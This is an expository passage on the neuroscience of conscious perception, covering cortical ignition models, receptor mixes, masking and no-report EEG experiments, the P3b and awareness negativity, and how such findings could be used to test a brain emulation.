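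Each area contains two groups of excitatory neurons and one inhibitory group, and the model tracks the average activity of each group. This level of detail corresponds roughly to level 3 of the 2008 roadmap. The connections between areas are based on experiments with tracers that travel backwards along nerve fibres. Differences in how strongly areas respond to excitatory input are based on counts of dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit.

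The researchers simulated a faint flash by injecting a small current into primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and faded soon after it stopped. This activity looked almost the same whether or not the rest of the cortex ignited. In prefrontal area 9/46d, activity on some trials had jumped to a high level by about 200 milliseconds and stayed there. This level did not depend on the strength of the current. On the other trials, activity rose a little and fell back. The ignited areas fired at about 40 spikes per second, compared with about 5 on trials without ignition. Trials with the same current differed only in their random noise.

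The researchers counted a trial as a detection if area 9/46d was still firing at more than 15 spikes per second late in the trial. The share of detections followed an S-shaped curve as the current increased, as it does in people and monkeys. But the model can't be used to test whether ignition accompanies perception, because the researchers defined detection by ignition.

More impressively, about 17 areas, mostly in frontal and parietal cortex, had two stable states, though the researchers had tuned the model to produce them in area 9/46d. The anatomical connections joined these areas into a network that ignited as a whole.

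To see why, the researchers reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory group. This circuit is stable when excitation is near 0 or near 0.5, and has a tipping point near 0.2. A stimulus temporarily removes the low stable state and the tipping point, so excitation climbs. When the stimulus ends, both return, and the circuit settles near 0.5 if excitation has passed the tipping point, or near 0 if it hasn't. A stronger stimulus makes excitation climb faster, so it is more likely to pass 0.2 before the stimulus ends.

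### How receptors change the outcome

The anatomical data did not show whether each connection between areas mainly reaches excitatory or inhibitory neurons, or which receptors it uses. Excitatory synapses in the cortex work mostly through AMPA receptors, which respond within a few milliseconds, and NMDA receptors, which keep current flowing for much longer. Klatzmann and colleagues varied the target cells and receptors separately for the feedforward and feedback parts of each pathway, and kept the measured connection strengths unchanged.

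After a brief, strong stimulus, activity returned to baseline everywhere in some of these versions of the cortex and persisted everywhere in others, including in sensory areas. Only some versions matched the recordings, with activity that persisted in association areas but faded in sensory ones. In those versions, feedforward connections mostly excite their targets through AMPA receptors, so the signal travels quickly. Feedback connections reach both excitatory and inhibitory neurons and rely more on NMDA receptors. Their input to inhibitory neurons helps keep sensory areas from igniting too. A separate search for versions that ignited within a realistic 130 to 200 milliseconds led to much the same settings.

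Feedback connections rely more on NMDA receptors only in relative terms. When a parietal area was stimulated, its feedback to visual cortex still produced a peak AMPA current more than five times the peak NMDA current.

Another test kept the wiring the same and changed only the receptors at connections within each area. With NMDA receptors providing 20 per cent of the local excitation, the frontal and parietal areas stayed active at an unrealistically high average of 173 spikes per second. With 80 per cent, the average was a plausible 40. With 100 per cent, the second stable state disappeared and no ignition lasted long.

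The settings that worked also implied that NMDA receptors' share of the total should fall from sensory areas up to association areas. This was surprising because research on working memory had emphasised AMPA receptors in sensory cortex and NMDA receptors in prefrontal cortex. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that sensory areas receive a lot of feedback, which uses more NMDA.

Klatzmann and colleagues checked the pattern against receptor densities in 109 regions of macaque cortex, measured by applying radioactive labels that bind to receptors in slices of tissue. The number of receptors of each type per neuron rose along the hierarchy, but the NMDA share fell. The correlation between that share and an area's position was −0.81 in the measurements and −0.71 in the model. When the researchers adjusted the model to match the measured densities, the association areas still ignited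 and the sensory areas still did not.

This is a decent held-out test, because the researchers chose the model's settings for the activity they produced, not to fit the receptor data. However, anatomical studies of human brains had already found a falling NMDA share. The more specific prediction is that NMDA's share is lowest at feedforward connections, higher at feedback connections and highest at local ones. As far as Klatzmann and colleagues know, nobody has measured this directly.

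A brain emulation with the correct wiring but the wrong receptors can fail to ignite. A scan at the level of synapses would show which cells each connection reaches, but a wiring diagram does not give the mix of receptors at each synapse. A team that guessed the mix could end up with an emulation whose visual cortex responds normally to a word but whose frontal cortex never ignites, or one whose whole cortex switches on and stays on.

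The model is too simple to provide the numbers such a team would need. It leaves out the layers of the cortex, the different kinds of inhibitory cell, the time signals take to travel along nerve fibres, and every structure below the cortex. Adding more detail could change which receptor settings work.

### Masked digits and faint stimuli

In the experiment by Del Cul and colleagues, twelve people looked for a digit that appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed by letters that masked it. The letters appeared 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. After each trial, people said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated its visibility. The experimenters recorded their EEG with 128 electrodes.

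The gap grew in even steps, but visibility rose sharply between 33 and 66 milliseconds, as people went from mostly missing the digit to mostly seeing it. The average threshold was about 44 milliseconds. The researchers looked for brain responses that followed the same S-shaped curve. Responses over visual cortex at about 85 and 150 milliseconds hardly changed with the gap. A later response, at around 200 milliseconds, grew with the gap but without a sudden jump. The jump appeared only from about 270 milliseconds, in the P3b, which many workspace theorists treat as a sign of ignition. The P3b's estimated sources were in frontal, parietal and temporal cortex on both sides of the brain, whichever side the digit had appeared on.

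The researchers also compared seen and missed digits at the same 50-millisecond gap, in the nine people who had enough trials of both kinds. Brain activity differed only from about 270 milliseconds. But missed digits still produced more late activity than a mask with no digit, which fits poorly with a strict version of ignition, in which activity on a missed trial should return fully to baseline. Some of these digits may have been partly seen, since people did better than chance at judging digits they rated as unseen at this gap.

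Del Cul and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics were fairly weak and that more sensitive methods might find earlier differences. They also could not tell whether the late activity was necessary for perception, since participants had to report on every trial.

Electrodes inside an animal's brain can follow a signal from one area to the next. In *The Threshold for Conscious Report*, Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018) recorded from the visual and frontal cortex of monkeys trained to report faint stimuli. Frontal activity was strong and sustained when a monkey reported a stimulus, but weaker and quick to fade when it did not. According to Klatzmann and colleagues, prefrontal activity in this and other monkey experiments began about 60 milliseconds after a stimulus and peaked at 150 to 200 milliseconds.

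Van Vugt and colleagues found that, in monkeys, a weak signal could get lost at several stages on its way to frontal cortex. They confirmed this by bypassing the eye and stimulating primary visual cortex directly with small electric currents. The state of the brain just before the stimulus also affected whether the monkey reported it. If an emulation failed to ignite, investigators could use the same approach to find the stage where the signal died out. The monkeys were working for a reward, though, so some of their frontal activity may have reflected the decision to respond.

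### Why the average cannot show a split

The steep curve reported by Del Cul and colleagues does not establish that responses split into two distinct groups. They averaged over many trials, and an average can rise steeply even if each single response is graded. Comparing seen with missed trials does not solve the problem. If people say "seen" whenever a graded response is large enough, sorting the trials by report will itself give the seen trials a larger average response.

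Variability across trials is more informative. Suppose a response has a baseline of 0 and a high level d, and that a fraction p of trials reach the high level. Noise with standard deviation s affects every trial. Then:

Mean = pd

Var = s² + p(1 − p)d²

The second term of the variance comes from switching between the two levels. It is zero when every trial is low or every trial is high, and largest when half the trials are high. The table uses s = 1 and d = 3, in arbitrary units, and compares the two-level response with a graded response that has the same means and constant noise.

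| Stimulus | Share of high trials (p) | Mean of either response | Standard deviation with a split | Standard deviation without a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| At threshold | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Very strong | 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing their means could not separate these two responses, but their standard deviations differ by 80 per cent at threshold. A histogram of the threshold trials would also have two peaks. If d were less than twice s, the peaks would merge, but the extra variance would remain.

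The noise may not be equal in the two states. *Robust transient neural dynamics during conscious perception* describes two MEG studies in which activity varied less from trial to trial when people consciously perceived the stimulus. If the noise in the high state were only 0.7, the standard deviation would be 1.73 at threshold and 0.7 for a very strong stimulus. There would still be a bump at threshold, but it would no longer be symmetrical.

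### Vowels in noise

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, used variability to look for a split in the brain activity of 20 listeners. The listeners heard 200-millisecond French vowels in continuous noise, at five levels of loudness from −13 to −5 decibels relative to the noise. Each level had about 160 trials per session, and other trials had no vowel.

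Every listener attended two sessions on different days. In the active session, they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was on a scale from 0 to 10. In the passive session, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks between them, such as clicking when a green circle appeared or answering quiz questions. They also occasionally answered a question about what was on their mind. The researchers varied which session came first.

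To get a single number from 64 electrodes, the researchers trained a classifier on each listener's EEG to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise alone. They then measured how far each trial fell on the "vowel" side of the classifier's boundary, at each moment after the sound. They considered three models of how this number depends on loudness:

- **Linear.** The response grows steadily with loudness, and at each level the trials form one bell-shaped curve.
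- **Non-linear.** The trials still form one bell-shaped curve at each level, but the average follows an S-shaped curve.
- **Bifurcation.** Each trial belongs either to a baseline state, which is the same as with no vowel, or to a high state. Louder vowels reach the high state more often, and the activity within that state can also grow.

The researchers left the linear model out of the formal comparison because it is a special case of the non-linear one, and they added a null model in which loudness had no effect. For each listener and each 30-millisecond window, they fitted the models to four-fifths of the trials and tested them on the rest. Testing on separate trials kept the bifurcation model from scoring higher just because it had more adjustable parameters.

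In the active session, the non-linear model did best for the first 250 milliseconds. From then until about 700 milliseconds, the bifurcation model did best most of the time, with a probability above 95 per cent that it describes more people than either of the other models does. That probability depends on which models were compared. Variability across trials also peaked at the threshold during this period, as the equation above predicts for a split. The audibility ratings had the same peak in all 20 listeners.

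Two further results are harder to explain with a graded response. When listeners missed the vowel, activity between 300 and 400 milliseconds stayed close to baseline however loud the vowel was. The state a trial probably belonged to also predicted whether the listener had reported hearing the vowel, although the researchers had not used any reports to fit the model. Klatzmann and colleagues later applied the same comparison to their simulated macaque cortex, where the split appeared after only about 100 milliseconds.

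In the passive session, the wave resembling the P3b disappeared, and so did the estimated activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. But other activity lasted until about 700 milliseconds, with a different pattern across the scalp, and it still varied most at intermediate levels of loudness. The peak in variability moved to louder vowels, as one would expect from people who weren't listening for them.

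A classifier trained on the active session picked up nearly all of the late activity in the passive session, but one trained on the passive session picked up only part of the late activity in the active session. Sergent and colleagues conclude that the passive activity is a core, and that a task adds further activity to it. They call this core a "global playground", where the brain shares information without a particular goal, and suggest that it turns into a workspace when a decision is needed.

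The late activity also predicted whether listeners would say that the sound was on their mind, which they did 19 per cent of the time when asked. But this analysis pooled all levels of loudness, and louder vowels produced both larger neural responses and more answers of "the sound", so part of the prediction could come from loudness alone.

### What the evidence for a split leaves open

A graded response can also produce a peak in variability, so the peak does not strictly prove that there are two stable states. If the response is steep and a listener's sensitivity drifts from trial to trial, small drifts cause large differences near the threshold, where the curve is steepest, and hardly any elsewhere. For example, if a response rises by 1.5 units per unit of input at its steepest point, and sensitivity drifts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the drift adds about (1.5 × 0.5)² = 0.56 to the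 variance there. Sergent and colleagues' non-linear model could not produce such a peak, because they assumed that its spread would change in proportion to its average. Their comparison therefore rules out a graded response with that kind of spread, but not a steep one with drifting sensitivity.

Unlike a living brain, an emulation can be returned to an earlier state, so investigators could use one to look for the tipping point directly. They could save the state of the simulated brain 150 milliseconds after a faint word, then restart it from that state many times, adding a slightly different push each time. If there are two stable states, the outcomes will fall into two groups even after the push has ended. If the response is merely steep, the outcomes will form a continuous range or return to baseline together.

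Passive listening, like other no-report designs, cannot stop people from thinking about the stimulus, which Block calls the "bored monkey" problem. Listeners in Sergent and colleagues' experiment had a reason to think about it, because a questionnaire at the end of each block asked how often they had heard and recognised a vowel. After the first block, they knew the question was coming. The researchers found the same late activity in seven more people who only ever took part in a passive session. This makes it unlikely that listeners were carrying over habits from the active task, but they may still have been thinking about the vowels.

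How widely the passive activity spread is also unclear. EEG locates sources poorly, and Sergent and colleagues say that the apparent frontal activity could have come from the temporal lobes. In that case, unreported sounds may have caused a split within or near auditory cortex, without the brain-wide spread that ignition requires. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that activity in frontal and parietal areas still splits when nobody has to report, although Klatzmann and colleagues cite it as showing this.

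Evidence from vision gives some reason for doubt. *Posterior but not frontal neural signatures of subjective visibility* (2026) used two independent tasks to separate visibility from report, and found signs of visibility only towards the back of the head. The Cogitate Consortium, which ran a large joint test of workspace theory and integrated information theory, did not find the second ignition that workspace theorists expected when an image disappears.

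### Looking for a split without reports at Reed College

Michael Pitts at Reed College and Michael Cohen at Amherst College have been looking for a visual version of Sergent and colleagues' result. Their project ran from August 2022 to August 2025 under a grant described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Bifurcation Dynamics in a No-Report Paradigm*.

In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (Cohen, Dembski and colleagues, 2024), 25 people watched for faces that appeared for about 8 milliseconds and were followed by a mask. The gap between face and mask had five evenly spaced lengths, from 17 to 83 milliseconds. The researchers adjusted the contrast for each person so that they saw almost none of the faces at the two shortest gaps, about half at the middle one and almost all at the two longest. In one half of the experiment, people reported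 whether they had seen a face. In the other, they pressed a button only when a green ring appeared. This task required them to watch where the faces appeared, but the faces did not help them do it, because the ring was just as likely to appear without a face as with one.

The researchers looked for a brain response with the same step as perception, one that differed little between the two short gaps or between the two long ones but jumped between short and long. They had chosen the time windows and electrodes beforehand, using a separate group of 15 people. The P3b showed the step when participants gave reports but disappeared when they didn't. Without reports, a negative wave over the front and centre of the head still showed the step at about 250 to 300 milliseconds. An earlier visual response grew roughly in line with the length of the gap. The awareness negativity, an earlier wave over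 visual areas that usually differs between seen and unseen stimuli, showed no clear step, though activity from the mask made it hard to measure.

The timing agrees quite well with the start of the split in Sergent and colleagues' listeners. But Cohen and colleagues tested for a step using average responses, and a graded response with a steep curve would also pass that test. Workspace theory also predicts that an ignited network should stay active for longer than this brief wave.

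Nicolacoudis, an undergraduate in Pitts's laboratory, removed the masks. Thirty people watched flickering noise in which faint striped patches appeared at five levels of contrast. They looked for occasional red dots while the researchers recorded their EEG, and reported on the patches only in a short session afterwards. In that session, they reported seeing 7, 11, 48, 83 and 91 per cent of the patches, from the lowest contrast to the highest.

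If brain activity followed the same step, the two highest contrasts should be hard for a classifier to tell apart, and the middle contrast should be easier to tell from its neighbours. Nicolacoudis found the opposite, as the classifier could reliably separate only the two highest contrasts from each other. When it had to distinguish patches from plain noise, its peak score was about 57 per cent at the second-highest contrast and 67 per cent at the highest (chance is 50 per cent). Scores rose non-linearly with contrast, but without a clear split. At the highest contrast, a stable late pattern also appeared without any report, whereas Cohen and colleagues had found this pattern only when people reported.

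These results are only weak evidence against ignition. People paid less attention to the patches while looking for red dots, so their threshold had probably moved to a higher contrast, just as the passive listeners' threshold moved to louder vowels. The second-highest contrast may then have been close to the new threshold. If so, a large difference between it and the highest contrast would be expected. People also rated the highest contrast as clearer than the second-highest, so their experience had not levelled off.

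A more basic limitation is that Nicolacoudis averaged the trials in groups of four before classifying them, to reduce noise. Near the threshold, most such groups would contain both high and low trials, and averaging them would produce the intermediate values that ignition is supposed to lack. Applying Sergent and colleagues' variability test to single trials from these recordings would better test whether visual responses split into high and low when participants don't report what they see.

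## The P3b wave

Researchers can hardly see a P3b without averaging trials, because even a large one reaches only about 8 microvolts and the rest of a person's EEG often fluctuates by more than that. But averaging can hide a split between two activity states. Many workspace theorists have treated the P3b as a sign of ignition. Experiments since 2012 have made this doubtful by showing that the wave usually shrinks or disappears when people see something irrelevant to their task. An emulated person could therefore see a word perfectly well and, like the original, produce no P3b.

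### From single trials to a wave

Suppose the voltage at one electrode varies with a standard deviation of about 10 microvolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. If a researcher aligns N trials to the moment the stimulus appeared and averages them, the standard deviation of this unrelated activity falls to 10/√N microvolts, which is 5 after 4 trials and about 0.9 after 130. A response that comes at the same time on every trial keeps its full size, so a wave of 8 microvolts stands out clearly after 130 trials.

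In *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception*, Boncompte and Cosmelli (2018) showed participants a screen full of flickering dots and asked them to press a button if they noticed one dot moving downwards, on the left or the right, for a tenth of a second. They adjusted the number of flickering dots so that each person would miss about half of the moving ones. After discarding trials spoiled by blinks and other interference, they had about 130 seen and 130 missed trials from each of 15 people. They subtracted the voltage just before the dot moved and averaged the seen and missed trials separately. On seen trials, a broad positive wave began about 300 milliseconds after the dot started to move. The wave was much smaller on missed trials.

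The P3b is part of a larger response called the P300, which Dembski, Koch and Pitts, in *Perceptual awareness negativity*, place at roughly 250 to 600 milliseconds after a stimulus. An earlier part, the P3a, is strongest nearer the front of the head. It appears when something unexpected grabs attention, and it also occurs in unconscious states. The P3b is strongest over parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head. Its timing changes with the task, so some researchers measure it between 300 and 400 milliseconds and others between 400 and 500. For an emulation, investigators would compute the voltages with a forward model and then average them as they would recorded voltages.

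### Why it looked like a sign of access

In many experiments with stimuli that are masked, faint or shown during the attentional blink, the P3b is large when people see the stimulus and small or absent when they miss it. This difference also appears within individuals. In Boncompte and Cosmelli's experiment, all 15 people had a larger average P3b for the dots they saw than for the dots they missed. Sights, sounds and touches can all produce the P3b, whereas earlier waves differ from one sense to another. It also starts late and spreads widely, as workspace theory predicts.

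But the well-known results of the "oddball" task never fitted this account well. In this task, which researchers often use to produce the P3b, people hear the same tone again and again and listen for a rare, different one. Only the rare tone produces a P3b, although people presumably hear both. Dembski and colleagues argue that a true correlate of consciousness should accompany every tone a person hears.

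Researchers have also linked the P3b to storing a stimulus in working memory, categorising it, updating expectations and choosing a response. All of these could result from seeing a stimulus and having to report it. In studies that Dembski and colleagues review, the P3b varied with visibility when people judged the magnitude of masked digits but not when they judged their colour. It also no longer differed between seen and unseen stimuli once people knew what to expect.

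### Squares that people weren't looking for

Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012), in *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, used the inattentional blindness design with 32 people. The participants looked at a grid of short white lines with a ring of red discs around it. Every second or so the lines turned to new angles for 300 milliseconds. Usually the new arrangement was random, but on 40 per cent of trials some of the lines formed a large square. The experiment had three phases of 600 trials each:

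1. People watched the ring for an occasional dim disc. Nobody had told them about the squares, which appeared 240 times.
2. After answering questions about any patterns they had noticed, people went back to watching for dim discs.
3. People ignored the ring and looked for an occasional diamond among the lines, so they now had to tell squares from diamonds.

After the first phase, half of the 32 people said they hadn't noticed any squares. After the second, all 32 said they had. Yet the squares produced a late positive wave at the top of the head only in the third phase, at about 420 to 460 milliseconds. Button presses could not explain the wave, because people pressed only for diamonds and the researchers excluded those trials.

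The researchers also found two earlier negative waves. The first, over the back of the head at 220 to 260 milliseconds, appeared whether or not people noticed the squares, so the brain apparently grouped the lines into a shape without awareness. The second, an example of the awareness negativity, came at 300 to 340 milliseconds and depended on awareness. In the people who missed the squares at first, it grew from −0.03 microvolts in the first phase to −0.43 in the second.

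Shafto and Pitts (2015) used the same three phases with line drawings of faces. The P3b again appeared only when the drawings mattered to the task.

### Visible and invisible, relevant and irrelevant

The three phases leave out one combination, a stimulus that matters to the task but that people don't see. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, added it by showing shapes and coloured lines for either 16 or 300 milliseconds before a mask. In some blocks 18 people looked for a particular shape, and in others for a particular number of red lines, so each kind of stimulus was relevant half the time. To remove the brain's response to the mask, the researchers subtracted the response to random white lines shown for the same length of time. The remaining P3b had these average sizes, in microvolts:

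| Stimulus | Relevant to the task | Irrelevant to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, 300 ms (visible) | 7.72 | Not significant |
| Colour, 300 ms (visible) | 8.28 | 1.73 |
| Shape, 16 ms (unseen) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Colour, 16 ms (unseen) | 1.31 | Not significant |

The P3b depended strongly on whether a stimulus was relevant to the task. Visible shapes produced no measurable P3b when people were looking for colours, but visible colours still produced a small one when people were looking for shapes. The summary "no P3b without relevance" therefore doesn't fit the colour result.

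The 1.31 microvolts for unseen colours raises a different problem, because it suggests that the P3b can occur without awareness. People may have glimpsed some of these colours. If every glimpse produced a full-sized P3b, they would have needed to see about 16 per cent of the brief colours to produce the 1.31 average. But in a test after the recording, none of the 18 people detected any brief colours in 30 attempts, despite being told to respond to the slightest impression. The researchers had excluded five others who did detect one. Occasional clear glimpses are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Weaker impressions on many trials remain possible, since the task during the recording was harder than the later test.

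Boncompte and Cosmelli also found a small but significant P3b when people missed the moving dot. Participants pressed the button only when certain, so they may have vaguely sensed movement on some of the missed trials. Dembski and colleagues regard the evidence for an unconscious P3b as preliminary. They base their argument on the opposite finding, conscious perception without a P3b, which researchers have reported much more often.

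### Masking without reports

In *Distinguishing the neural correlates of perceptual awareness and post-perceptual processing*, Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of animals and objects, using masks to make the pictures either visible or invisible. People reported what they saw on only half of the trials. Visible pictures produced a robust P3b on those trials and none on the others.

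In 2024, Cohen and colleagues published a five-step version with masked faces, which likewise produced a P3b only when people made reports. Even with reports, visibility alone doesn't explain the wave's size well. The wave grew significantly when the gap between face and mask increased from 67 to 83 milliseconds, although people already saw 89 per cent of the faces at 67 milliseconds and 95 per cent at 83. Perhaps people became more confident or found the judgement easier.

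### Did irrelevant stimuli look fainter?

People pay less attention to a stimulus when they don't have to report it, and attention can change how strong its contrast looks. In *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) asked whether the P3b disappears without reports only because people see the stimulus less vividly.

In the first experiment, people counted green rings while striped patches appeared at a contrast of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards they adjusted a patch to match the ones they had seen, setting its contrast to 0.33 on average. After a second round, in which they reported on the patches, they set it to 0.57. The increase was probably not due to practice, because a separate group who reported in both rounds gave similar answers each time. The patches therefore seemed fainter when people didn't have to report on them, at least in memory.

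The researchers then recorded EEG from another 20 people and added a round with reports in which the patches really were fainter, at 0.3. People remembered these as fainter too, with an average setting of 0.39 compared with 0.60. The P3b disappeared in the round without reports, but it was not significantly smaller for the faint patches than for the strong ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the P3b does not reflect awareness. Their result counts against faintness as the reason the P3b disappeared, although a non-significant difference in 20 people doesn't establish that the two waves were the same size. It counts less against workspace theory. Ignition is all-or-none in that theory, so a workspace theorist could also expect similar P3bs from a faint patch and a strong patch if both cross the threshold. People also made the settings from memory, and they may have forgotten the irrelevant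 patches faster.

### How anyone knows that the squares were visible

Boncompte and Cosmelli criticise how Pitts and his co-workers established that people had seen the irrelevant stimuli. In experiments with reports, people answer within a second or so of each trial. In the inattentional blindness experiments, they answered a questionnaire after 600 trials, about stimuli that had not mattered to them and had appeared, on average, more than five minutes earlier. Such answers can show that someone noticed squares during the block, but not that they saw one on any particular trial.

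Pitts and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that people who noticed the squares probably saw only some of them. Only 7 of the 32 people estimated seeing more than 100 of the 240 squares. If a person saw 40 per cent of the squares and each of those produced a P3b of 8 microvolts, the average across all the squares would be only 3.2 microvolts.

Boncompte and Cosmelli also suggest that people may become conscious of irrelevant things at less regular times, because nothing makes them hurry. To see what this would do to the average, suppose that each P3b is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, and that its timing varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 80. The peak of the average would be lower by this factor:

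60 / √(60² + 80²) = 0.6

An 8-microvolt wave would then appear to be only 4.8 microvolts. If people also saw only 40 per cent of the stimuli, the average would peak at 1.9 microvolts, which a small experiment could miss.

This objection is reasonable for the 2012 experiment but weaker against the later ones. In the 2014 experiment, the visible stimuli lasted 300 milliseconds, and people detected about 98 per cent of them when looking for them. Variation in timing would have to be very large, with a standard deviation of about 230 milliseconds, to reduce an 8-microvolt wave to 2 microvolts on its own. It would also spread the wave into a long, low bump that researchers could look for.

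### Reading perception from the eyes

Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, judged from people's eyes whether they had seen a face, so they didn't need to ask on every trial. The faces were so faint that people saw about half of them. When people reported seeing a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more, and they made fewer of the tiny eye movements called microsaccades. The researchers used machine learning to recognise this pattern, then applied it to identical faces that people had been told to ignore. For instance, some people reported only on faces in the corners of the screen and ignored those near the centre.

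The researchers recorded EEG from 65 people in this experiment. The awareness negativity was about the same with and without reports. The late positivity, which includes the P3b, was significantly larger with reports, and Kronemer and colleagues describe it as dependent on reporting. The eye measurements must have misclassified some trials, which would make any difference between seen and missed faces look smaller. But this should have weakened the awareness negativity too, so these errors probably don't explain why the P3b was smaller without reports.

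Using functional MRI, the same team found that ignored faces still produced more activity when people apparently saw them. The increases were in visual cortex, the thalamus and midbrain, and areas of frontal and parietal cortex involved in attention and control. Most remained after the researchers controlled for eye movements. Sergent and colleagues' passive listeners also kept some late activity after losing the P3b. A missing P3b is therefore poor evidence that a stimulus has activated only sensory cortex. Functional MRI is too slow to show whether the widespread activity produced by the faces came at the time of the P3b or earlier. The frontal activity is also hard to reconcile with *Posterior but not frontal neural signatures of subjective visibility*.

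*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* (Hense, Peters et al., 2026) suggests that late activity also depends on what people see. In the experiment, 85 people counted rectangles crossing the middle of a screen while lines that formed an abstract face appeared in the background. Some knew nothing about the lines, some expected lines, and some expected a face. Compared with people who noticed nothing, those who saw only lines had a stronger early negativity but no significant late positive wave. Those who saw a face also had late positive waves, starting at about 350 milliseconds, although the face had nothing to do with the counting.

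Hense and colleagues found no significant effect at the electrode where researchers usually measure the P3b, so they don't call these waves P3bs. But the first wave was strongest at a nearby electrode, and another laboratory might have called it a P3b. The people who saw a face also counted less accurately than those who noticed nothing, so the face may have distracted them. The researchers found no sign that counting accuracy explained the brain responses, but they too waited until afterwards to ask people what they had seen.

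### The awareness negativity as a rival

Dembski and colleagues argue that an earlier wave, the awareness negativity, is a better marker of experience than the P3b, which may come too late and depend too much on the task. In vision, the awareness negativity usually appears over the back of the head between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. It tends to be largest on the side opposite the stimulus, which suggests that it comes from sensory cortex. Sounds produce a similar wave further forward, and touch seems to produce one too. The auditory wave also appeared when people mistakenly thought they heard bits of speech in pure noise. Dembski and colleagues propose that these waves are versions of a single signal that marks the start of sensory experience, about 120 to 200 milliseconds after a stimulus.

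They require a true correlate of consciousness to be present whenever a person experiences the stimulus and absent whenever the person doesn't, so a few good counterexamples are enough to rule out a candidate. They reject the P3b by this rule. They also examine six studies that failed to find the visual negativity. Five showed stimuli on one side of the screen but pooled recordings from both sides of the head, which can hide a wave that is stronger on one side. The sixth used only faces, which produce a negative wave of their own at about the same time.

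One of these explanations, pooling, looks doubtful. Dembski and colleagues say that an experiment with moving stimuli, apparently Boncompte and Cosmelli's, would have shown a significant negativity if the researchers had compared seen and missed trials on the side of the head opposite the target. But Boncompte and Cosmelli report making this comparison at three pairs of electrodes and finding no significant difference, so pooling does not explain their result. They could easily have missed a weak wave, though, because they had only 15 participants and a very small target.

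Attention is a more serious difficulty, because it usually differs between seen and missed stimuli too. In the 2014 experiment, the negativity for visible shapes was −3.19 microvolts when they were relevant and −1.58 when they weren't. Pitts and colleagues suggest that another attention-related wave might overlap with the negativity, or that the negativity's timing might vary more for irrelevant stimuli. They also suggest that the negativity might itself reflect attention to objects, in which case researchers may not yet have found any clear correlate of awareness in scalp recordings.

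In the 2024 experiment with masked faces, the awareness negativity grew significantly without reports when the gap between face and mask increased from 17 to 33 milliseconds. Yet in the half of the experiment with reports, people saw only 1 per cent of the faces at the shorter gap and 4 per cent at the longer one. The negativity then stayed the same between 50 and 67 milliseconds, where the share of faces seen rose from 58 to 89 per cent. Cohen and colleagues concluded that this wave might not be a signature of awareness. They favoured the later frontal wave that had shown a clear step, and suggested that a large P3b can conceal it when people give reports. The experiment is not a decisive counterexample, because the measured signal may have mixed the awareness negativity with the usual response to faces.

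The evidence for the awareness negativity depends on the same uncertain checks of what people saw. If end-of-block questionnaires are too weak to show that conscious perception can occur without the P3b, they are also too weak to show that it always occurs with the negativity. It would be better to measure both waves in an emulation than to replace one with the other.

### A sound test for people who cannot respond

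Some people who survive a severe brain injury can't speak or follow instructions reliably. Doctors distinguish unresponsive wakefulness, in which the eyes open but the person shows no sign of awareness, from the minimally conscious state, in which the person shows clear but inconsistent signs. Dehaene, Naccache and their colleagues introduced the local-global test in 2009 to look for conscious processing in such patients without needing them to respond.

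Patients hear sequences of five tones. In one version, most sequences are four identical tones followed by a different one, and a few are five identical tones. The different tone is a local surprise because it breaks the pattern set less than a second earlier. It evokes an early brain wave called the mismatch negativity, which Dembski and colleagues say also occurs during sleep and in some comas.

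After many sequences ending in a different tone, a sequence of five identical tones is a global surprise. No single tone stands out, so a listener can notice the change only by remembering the pattern of earlier sequences. Healthy people who are paying attention and have worked out the pattern respond with a P3b. The P3b is usually missing if they are busy with something else or never notice the pattern, so a conscious person can fail the test through inattention.

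How often conscious people lack a P3b depends on who they are and what they are doing:

- **Healthy people with a relevant stimulus.** In Boncompte and Cosmelli's visual task, all 15 people had a larger P3b on seen trials. With no failures in 15, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent (95 per cent confidence). A larger average is also an easier criterion than a statistically significant effect in each person, which is what a diagnosis would need.
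- **Healthy people with an irrelevant stimulus.** Most of the experiments above found no P3b even after averaging over a whole group. They didn't set out to diagnose individuals, but a failure rate close to 100 per cent would be unsurprising.
- **Minimally conscious patients.** Dembski and colleagues cite one study in which 10 of 11 such patients had no P3b. With so few patients, the true failure rate could lie anywhere from about 59 to nearly 100 per cent.

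They cite another study that found no significant P3b across 68 recordings from minimally conscious patients, or across 24 from patients who were conscious but impaired. Fourteen healthy volunteers showed a clear P3b. These are group results, so they don't show what share of individual patients would fail the test, but a reliable test should have detected a P3b in the conscious patients as a group.

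Many brain-injured patients who show behavioural signs of consciousness have no detectable P3b. Injury may have damaged the cells that generate the wave, and patients may drift in and out of sleep or have trouble keeping the pattern in mind. The wave's timing and position also vary more in patients than in healthy people. An emulation with small errors in its wiring or chemistry might resemble these patients more than it resembles a healthy volunteer.

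### Using the P3b to test an emulation

The P3b is still useful for checking an emulation, as long as investigators treat it as a sign of a processing stage that depends on task relevance. In a healthy person, a visible word should usually produce a large P3b when it matters to the task and little or none when it doesn't. To reproduce this difference, an emulation has to take in the instructions, remember them and process the word accordingly.

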